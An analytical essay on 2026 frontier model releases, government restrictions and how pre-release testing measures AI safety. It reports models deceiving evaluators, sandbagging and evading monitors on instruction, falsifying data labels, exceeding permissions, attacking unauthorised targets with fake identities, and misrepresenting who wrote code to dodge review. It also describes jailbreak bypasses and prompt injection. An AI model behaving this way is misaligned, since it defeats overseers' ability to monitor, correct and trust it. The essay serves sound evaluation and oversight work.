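Less than three months later, on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public. Dianne Penn told Fortune that the company had become more confident in its safeguards. Nolan adds that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, and a company about to seek investors has a reason to want its best product on sale. Both motives may have played a part, so the test results are better evidence about the safeguards than the timing of the release.

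Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Specialist testing organisations also failed to find one for long agentic tasks, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress. In Anthropic's own test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to extract help with a short offensive task, and could restart or rewind whenever a safeguard stopped it. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. Anthropic reported no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that the attacker sometimes succeeded on the simpler ones.

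Those 1,000 hours of bounty testing give limited assurance. If nobody finds a universal jailbreak in that time, one can be fairly confident that testers of similar skill would need more than about 330 hours on average to find one, but not that they would need 10,000. A hypothetical hundred attackers, each working ten hours a week, would match the whole bounty in a week. Anthropic put the total at thousands of hours, including testing by its own staff, the US government, the British institute and private firms. That is stronger evidence, but attackers could still spend more time than the testers did.

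Anthropic used a cruder safeguard for biology, blocking most of the subject. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. One reason it stopped trusting that approach was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at this without any training for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

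This time Anthropic limited the model's capability in particular subjects, while access and price both improved. Programmers benefited. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. Anthropic chose that testimonial, so the result is hardly typical. The safeguards had improved since April, but Anthropic could release the model in June partly because it was willing to accept blunt ones.

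### Nineteen days off sale

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. If developers follow that advice, ordinary customers may have to show documents even to use a model that already blocks dangerous subjects.

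The letter gave no details of the national security concern. It came after Amazon reported a bypass. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case the bypass had also made Fable 5 write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's main defence was its finding that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Opus 4.8 was one of the eight, but the order left it on sale.

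Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw "any factual basis for this action". The Commerce Department had effectively banned the models, but according to Anthropic, the department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

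The government's worry still makes sense when judged by what the bypass might have led to rather than by what it produced. Officials had feared since the spring that criminals could use Mythos's skill to attack critical computer networks, and only the safeguards kept that skill from Fable 5's users. Within three days of launch, the government knew that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, had bypassed those safeguards. On that Friday officials had no agreed way to tell a harmless gap from the first step towards a universal jailbreak, and the British institute had already made progress towards one. A short pause to investigate would have been easier to defend than an order with no stated evidence and no end date.

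Politics may also have played a part in the order. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and announced "a cyber weapon called Mythos". The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reported that Anthropic was also in a wider legal and regulatory dispute with the government. This doesn't show that the order was a reprisal, but it does make the order a poor guide to how a government would treat a developer it trusted.

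The government began lifting the ban on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of American organisations. Fable 5, the public version, did not return until 1 July. Officials evidently found it easier to trust a short list of known users than a classifier, perhaps because the members of a vetted programme can be identified.

By then Anthropic had added the stricter classifier against Amazon's method. It had also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, a large allocation of computing power for tests, engineers to help with them, and advance copies of its threat reports. It opened a public programme for reporting jailbreaks. Subscribers were supposed to get Fable 5 at no extra charge for two weeks. They got it for four days in June and seven in July, when they could use it for no more than half of their weekly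 limits.

Users lost all access for 19 days, and the stricter classifier limited what programmers could do for longer than that. Earlier access for government testers may improve safety more in the long run, because it lets officials raise such an objection before launch.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was about whether a particular jailbreak was serious, and there was no common standard for judging that. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft's first two criteria cover what an attacker gains, and the other two cover how quickly that could lead to a real attack.

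| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | It speeds up even experts considerably |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow target | One technique works for many offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It requires specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

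A developer would use the scores to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic would start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

In June Anthropic had not said how it would combine the four scores, and the method could greatly change a jailbreak's rating. Suppose, for illustration, that each score runs from 0 to 3. A jailbreak that everyone knows, that works first time and on any target, but that yields only what weaker models already offer, would score 0 for capability gain and 3 on each of the others. Those scores add up to an alarming 9 out of 12, but multiplying them gives 0. In its complaint about the June order, Anthropic in effect argued that a zero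 for capability gain should be decisive, which points towards multiplying the scores, or at least towards a rule that no jailbreak can rate as severe without a real gain.

There are good reasons to hesitate over such a rule. It needs a quick, honest comparison with other models, and the developer whose product is at risk is usually best placed to run it. The result also changes over time, because a jailbreak's score falls whenever a stronger open-weight model comes out. An outside body could run the comparison, and CAISI is an obvious candidate because it already tests both kinds of model. OpenAI said in September that it, too, was working with industry partners on a common rating system. With a shared scale, the government and Anthropic could at least have argued over something specific on 12 June.

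### The executive order and GPT-5.6

The government had started designing a review process ten days before it acted against Fable 5. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies until 1 August to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). As part of the testing, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the first trusted partners.

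The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so a partner stage could follow before public release. News reports often described the 30 days simply as a review before public release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

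The order also rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence for new models. But it left the government's other powers in place, and ten days later the government used export controls to impose restrictions stricter than a licence. Developers could therefore face compulsory restrictions at short notice, while the voluntary process did not exist yet.

OpenAI launched next. On 26 June it announced three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and said that at the government's request it would first offer them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. AsiaOne reported that there were roughly 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and defenders, and should not become the long-term default. The company agreed to it because it thought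 this was the quickest route to a wide release. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, similarly objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with no law, process or oversight. She and Altman want different amounts of regulation, but both would prefer a published rule to a private list.

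The preview limited access for 13 days. On 9 July OpenAI opened the models to the public at the prices it had announced in June. Fable 5 was also unavailable for the first five days of the preview, which left the American public without the best model from either company.

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the new safeguards let ordinary users get their work done and whether they stopped abuse. About 20 approved customers could answer the first question only in part and the second hardly at all. Much of the search for weaknesses seems to have happened earlier. By the day the preview began, OpenAI had used over 700,000 hours of computing, measured on an older Nvidia chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and it gave about the same figure at general release. At a hypothetical $2 an hour, that is about $1.4 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's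 size.

The safeguards worked differently from Fable 5's. When a classifier suspected serious misuse, it could pause the answer while a larger model read the whole conversation and decided whether to release it. A harmless user would lose some time but still get the answer, and OpenAI could update the larger model's checks without retraining a classifier. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Because that figure counts potentially harmful activity, it doesn't show how much of the increase affected honest users. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards caused some friction and let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

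OpenAI argued that blocking too much is a security risk, because it stops defenders from testing and repairing systems while attackers turn to open-source models. This was a fair criticism of Anthropic's approach, but the two companies were judging different models. OpenAI had rated Sol below its "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and parts of exploits but never produced a complete working attack on its own.

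GPT-5.6's test results also suggest that Glasswing's head start lasted roughly three months, the time since Mythos Preview's release. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws into attacks, OpenAI reported 73.5% for Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 47.9% for its own previous model. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, so ordinary customers didn't get that ability from Sol. But a second company now had a model with that ability, and preventing its misuse depended on both companies' safeguards.

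The order's timetable would take a larger share of a developer's lead than the GPT-5.6 preview did. A full 30-day government review followed by a 13-day preview would take 43 days, just over a third of the four months or so that open-weight models have recently needed to catch up in general ability. Developers could save some of that time by running their own tests during the government review.

### GPT-6 Astra, September

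OpenAI itself delayed GPT-6 Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that on 7 August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, that work was still on hold while OpenAI moved it to more secure systems.

On 1 September OpenAI described some of its evidence for rating Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the benchmark's flaws during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed over the summer, on which Astra far outperformed Sol. During the test Astra discovered two unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In a separate expert assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

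Two days later OpenAI released it to vetted organisations and planned to release it to paying customers within days. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the first stage was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. A few days is enough to install some updates, but few large companies could find and fix many vulnerabilities and test the fixes in that time.

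The more important restriction covered only advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers got access to it first, and wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, the model would refuse such work. This is close to Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos, and it let OpenAI open the model to paying users quickly without giving up the head start.

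The extra protection interrupted customers' work, as OpenAI had warned. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex were better off than developers using the API, because OpenAI might ask them to review a flagged action instead of ending the task, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's work with tools, which it says takes significant computing power, but it has not said how much of the expense it passes on to customers.

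Astra was safer than Sol in some respects but harder to monitor, which shows why it is risky to treat safety as a single quantity. It refused 91.5% of requests that used a set of known jailbreak methods, compared with 59% for Sol, and kept more strictly to the limits that users set. But developers watch a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over what it wrote there. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI released it because it misbehaved less often on its own initiative, and because these failures came mostly from tests that had instructed it to hide. That was a reasonable risk on the evidence from September, though it leaves OpenAI relying more on the model's good behaviour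 and less on its own ability to catch bad behaviour.

### GPT-6.1 held back, GPT-6.2 released

OpenAI had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately say what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking back.

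Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, described the problem as a trade-off in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Jain said a model has to stay within its task while also "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. An agent that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that always looks for a way around will sometimes do things it shouldn't. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than GPT-6 Astra but worse at staying within its task. Classifiers for dangerous topics would not have helped much, because the problem could arise in any long task.

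This time OpenAI sacrificed both access and capability for safety, based on its own tests. The timing was awkward because the company's developer conference was the next day. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement between the two versions, and OpenAI still sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. The company has not published enough about the failed version to show how close the decision was.

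GPT-6.2 Astra followed later in the autumn. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. It went to paying subscribers and developers at launch, without an earlier stage for vetted organisations, although OpenAI put it at the same Critical level for cybersecurity. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reported that the safeguards still restricted certain high-risk cyber requests and that approved defenders could apply through Daybreak.

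GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper and more capable than September's model, and it opened to ordinary customers sooner. Part of the tradeoff was that the October release never happened. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements, which include written safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use), slow its releases. The main drawback for customers was therefore a longer wait for new models.

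Google appears to have settled on a similar division, with its separate cyber version of Gemini 4 Carbon.

### The releases compared

In this table, general release means sale to paying customers without vetting. It did not necessarily give free users access to the best model. In July, for example, OpenAI gave them Terra, its mid-range model, in its work and coding tools. Prices are those at launch, per million input tokens and per million output tokens.

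| Model | Who had access first | Price | Blocked uses | Time to general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Glasswing partners | Over $20 and over $100 | The main limit was on who could use it | Never released generally |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Everyone who paid | $10 and $50 | Cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, distillation, some AI development | None, then 19 days off sale |
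| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | Glasswing partners; from 26 June, a set of US organisations | $10 and $50 | Fable 5's blocks, with those on cybersecurity lifted | Never released generally |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | About 20 customers approved by the government | $5 and $30 | Prohibited cyber and biology help; some security work without verification | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Vetted organisations | $10 and $50 | Advanced cybersecurity work, except for approved testers and defenders | Days |
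| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No customers | None | All outside use | Not released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, autumn | Paying subscribers and developers | $8 and $40 | Certain high-risk cyber requests, except for approved defenders | None |

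## How much of a model's quality can be tested before release?

Developers based most of the 2026 release decisions on tests, and what a test can reveal depends on the quality it measures. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) distinguishes search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from experience qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna, which become clear only in use. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described a third kind, credence qualities, which buyers can hardly judge even after use. For example, a customer can usually tell whether a repair solved the problem but not whether all of it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, 2020).

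Medical care has qualities of all three kinds, and so does a frontier model.

| | Buyers can judge before paying | Buyers can judge after use | Buyers can hardly judge at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | Waiting time | Whether the pain went away | Whether the operation was necessary |
| Frontier model | Speed, price per token | Whether its code works in the customer's own product | Whether it would help an attacker |

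*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. We would expect this pattern if surgeons recommended unnecessary operations mainly to patients who couldn't tell they were unnecessary, though doctors' families may just be healthier.

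A model's coding skill has search, experience and credence qualities. A benchmark or a free trial gives a first impression, and months of work show whether the code is reliable, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. Customers who pay by the token also can't tell whether the model needed all the tokens it used, just as car owners can't tell whether they needed all the repairs a mechanic made. Safety is mostly a credence quality, one that customers can't readily judge even after use. A year without an incident could be due to safety or luck, and the victims of misuse may never learn that a model was involved.

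Nelson argues that buyers of experience goods keep sellers fairly honest because they can refuse to buy again. That works for coding skill, but customers won't stop buying over a safety failure they never hear about. Medicine is also a credence good, meaning that buyers often can't judge its quality even afterwards, so it relies on other arrangements. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of separating doctors from pharmacies, so that doctors don't profit from the drugs they prescribe. Outside evaluators do a similar job for AI models. Price (2022), in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI*, calls medical AI a credence good too, and argues that it needs systematic evaluation because judgements made in the moment are not enough.

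### What developers test

Anthropic used five main kinds of test on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and other developers use much the same ones.

| Test | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability benchmark | The model works through a fixed set of tasks | Repairing bugs in open-source software |
| Dangerous-ability test | Testers measure how far the model could help with weapons, hacking or AI research | Security tests on the Firefox browser |
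| Attack by testers | Staff, contractors and bounty hunters try to get past the safeguards | The bug bounty |
| Behavioural audit | AI systems put the model through simulated situations and score what it does | Checks for misleading users |
| Pilot use | Staff or early customers use the model for real work | Staff reports and automated monitoring |

Using a model for real work reveals failures that few people would think to test for. Anthropic's list of ways Mythos 5 fell short of human researchers includes a case in which the model tried to claim that a person had written its code, to avoid a second review.

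People still have to interpret the results. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel ones, but said this was much less clear than for its previous models. The results also depend on which version the testers used. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to measure the model's underlying ability and Fable 5 to measure what the public would get. Fable 5's customers may therefore be unable to do the dangerous things Mythos 5 does in tests, but a low score for Fable 5 doesn't show what they could do if its safeguards failed.

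### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and testers try n requests that resemble real use. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no failure would be below 5%, so testers who see none can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

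By the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, regulators require this calculation for side effects that never appeared in trials. If 3,000 patients took a drug and none had liver failure, the drug could still cause it in one patient in 1,000.

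AI models handle far more requests than a drug has patients. If a model passes 100,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures a day for a service that handles a billion requests daily. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower that upper limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure.

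The limit is even higher for small groups of users. If only 500 of the 100,000 tests were in Swahili (an invented figure), the failure rate for Swahili speakers could be as high as 0.6%. The limit also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a report of no side effects means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an automated grader catches only half of a model's failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

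A test with too few runs can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had also stopped at 100 runs for Astra, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

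### Situations the testers did not try

The rule of three holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a small change in the situation can greatly change how a model behaves. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

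The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 simulations, or 12%. In some, it created fake identities to persuade developers to accept malicious code into their projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it still went after outside targets in 2 of 500 simulations. On its own, OpenAI's result of zero could easily have led someone to conclude that Astra stays within its limits, although OpenAI warned against drawing that conclusion.

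Customers use a model in far more ways than testers can try. They leave instructions vague, connect odd tools and give a model tasks that last for days. Apollo had three days to test Astra, so it couldn't have watched a week-long task to the end. People also change what they ask for when a model improves, so records of how they used the previous model contain few examples of the new requests.

Medical AI has had similar trouble. Price describes a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that turned out to predict it poorly in hospitals. One possible reason is that its inputs included whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. If so, it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected.

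### Abilities that nobody drew out

Success on a test shows that a model can do the task, but failure may only mean that the testers worded the task badly, supplied poor tools or stopped too soon. Test results therefore give a minimum estimate of ability, whereas a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell needs a maximum. The gap between the ability testers measure and the model's actual ability is called under-elicitation.

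Testers can't close the gap simply by raising every setting. On Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which a model runs a simulated business, Anthropic found that Fable 5 did best at high effort, not maximum effort. Mistakes in test setup can also make scores wrong. OpenAI misconfigured Astra's health tests and corrected the published scores on 22 September, 19 days after the model's release.

After release, thousands of skilled people try different wordings and tools, and share what works. Developers can prepare by testing a version trained not to refuse, as Anthropic did in part of its audit, or by giving the model better tools and more attempts. They can also treat a near miss as a pass. None of these methods can establish the most a model can do, because someone may later find a better one. A model might also underperform on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Astra could do this undetected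 when OpenAI told it to.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters because a model might behave better when it suspects a test.

Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read records of another copy's work and say which came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a name like "solution".

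A model that can recognise a test may not think about being tested while it works, so testers read its written reasoning to find out. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Partly for this reason, Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether the model was well behaved.

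In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when the situation appears real and in 0.1% when it appears to be a test.

| Invented example | Share of cases in which the model suspects a test | Misbehaviour observed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious test | 99% | 0.11% |
| Realistic test | 50% | 0.55% |
| Real use | 5% | 0.96% |

The obvious test understates the problem almost ninefold. A test can also overstate it, because a model that takes its environment to be simulated may be careless. In the UK institute's simulations, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't yet say how much this affected Astra's attacks.

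One remedy is to set aside cases where the model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this in comparing Astra with Sol on replayed company tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But this works only when the model writes its suspicion down, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was often aware of being evaluated or graded without writing it down. Anthropic therefore also looked for this awareness in the model's internal workings and tried suppressing it to see whether behaviour changed. This check is more direct, but it depends on finding the right part to suppress.

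### Benchmarks wear out

A benchmark becomes less useful as models improve, because once most models score near the top, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Its questions and answers also spread online and end up in training data.

Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software with tests that check each repair. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct repairs. Memorised answers raise a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so the total doesn't show how good the model is. Anthropic still reported a score on the benchmark when it released Fable 5 in June, alongside scores on newer versions.

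Health benchmarks have a different weakness. Longer answers tend to do better on HealthBench because it scores them against a list of points that a good answer should make. OpenAI corrects for this, for example by subtracting 1.47 points on the professional version for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.2 points on that version but by only 1.3 on the original. OpenAI thinks the original is nearing the point where remaining differences are mostly noise.

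Replacing old benchmarks solves the problem but makes results harder to compare over time. OpenAI dropped two tests of hidden malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them, and it warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable with new ones. A developer may have good reasons to keep changing its tests, but doing so makes it harder for customers to see whether its models are getting safer.

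### Attackers search for the weakest point

An average score is a reasonable summary of how a model handles ordinary requests, but a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker keeps trying and then repeats whatever works. Suppose a model always refuses 999 of 1,000 harmful requests and always answers the other one. It scores 99.9%, but once the successful wording spreads, every attacker can use it.

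The number of attempts therefore matters. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping that a model reading it will obey them. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's own automated tests. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The two sets of attacks differ, so the number of attempts explains only part of the gap between the two Astra results. But someone deciding whether to let Astra read their email should give more weight to the 8.5%.

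OpenAI also tests against attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. Some attacks come from AI systems that OpenAI did not use in training, to check that Astra has not just learned to resist the attacks it saw there. These are better tests than an average over fixed prompts.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong, but a test without failures can provide more information. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that it refuses once may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sending the request many times, or sometimes by reading the probabilities that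 the model assigns to particular words.

Small chances add up over many requests, but a few requests often account for much of the danger, so the method Jones and colleagues propose concentrates on the riskiest ones. They found that when the probabilities for these requests are written as powers of ten, so that 0.01% becomes 10 to the power −4, the size of the exponent tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the invented example below, that factor is three quarters.

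| Number of requests | Exponent | Riskiest request's chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | About 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | About 2% (forecast) |

The researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample and then extend it. To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and used small samples to predict the worst case in much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and their method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

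A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 0.1% could mean a true rate of 0.01% or 1%. The researchers tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than their samples, so using the method for billions of requests assumes that the trend continues. The method also relies on future requests resembling the sample. That may be reasonable for health questions from the public, but attackers change their requests as they learn what works.

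### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on past conversations with users. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took stored conversations with an existing model, removed details that identified users and cut each conversation off after a user's message. They had the new model write the next answer, then searched its answers for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted the known kinds. After release, they counted the same kinds in real use and compared the two counts.

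A study of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of one changed by at least half between models, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. That comparison covers only the kinds that both methods measured. Across all 20 kinds, the replays were right 84% of the time.

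The replays did less well against the guess that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, they came closer to the actual rate than that guess did for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but were no better on average, partly because many rates barely moved. Where the rate changed by at least half, the replays came closer for 8 of 11 kinds. So they are more useful for spotting a change than for measuring a stable rate.

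The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real service, which they may be able to fix.

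Replays are likely to miss very rare failures. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. The sample of 1.3 million conversations also excluded business customers and any conversation with an attached file, so the results are weaker evidence about those uses.

Work by agents is harder to replay because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using the original record, a copy of the code from that time and examples of past responses. A judge that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when that model had none of these aids.

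OpenAI used this method before releasing Astra, on 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Astra searched for passwords and keys more often than Sol did, although it misbehaved less overall. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a wider harmful plan. By the rule of three, such actions could still occur in up to about one task in 18,000.

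Outsiders usually can't see a developer's stored conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A university could use the public data to compare several companies' models, though the researchers checked the method only on OpenAI's.

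### Safety cases

No single test can show whether a model is safe enough, so a developer has to combine the results of several. A safety case is a written argument that does this. It starts with a specific claim, such as "staff can use this model for coding without serious damage to the company's systems", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Reviewers can then challenge the weakest step, which is easier than judging a long list of scores.

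In an invented example, a model attempts something seriously harmful in 1 task in 10,000 and a monitor misses 10% of those attempts, which leaves one undetected attempt per 100,000 tasks. This assumes the monitor does as well on real attempts as it did in tests. A model that misbehaves deliberately may also try to hide it, and Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to. If the monitor missed half of the attempts, the rate would be one in 20,000. Both figures could also be less reliable if the model recognizes that it is being tested, since it might then look better behaved and its reasoning might look easier to monitor.

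Most of a safety case's value comes from listing its assumptions so that other people can check them, because the case itself adds no evidence. A company under pressure to release can write a persuasive case from weak tests. An outside reviewer with access to the test records would be a partial defence against this.

### What developers can know, and when

| Quality | Before release | After release |
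|---|---|---|
| Speed, price per token and scores on fixed tasks | Known | Speed may change as demand grows |
| Usefulness for a customer's own work | Partly known, from trials and similar tasks | Known after some weeks or months |
| Common misbehaviour | Partly known, often to within a factor of a few | The developer can measure it |
| Dangerous abilities | A minimum | The minimum rises as users find better methods |
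| Resistance to attack | The effort that testers spent without success | The effort that real attackers needed, if anyone catches them |
| Very rare failures and new kinds of use | Mostly unknown | Known only if someone notices and reports them |

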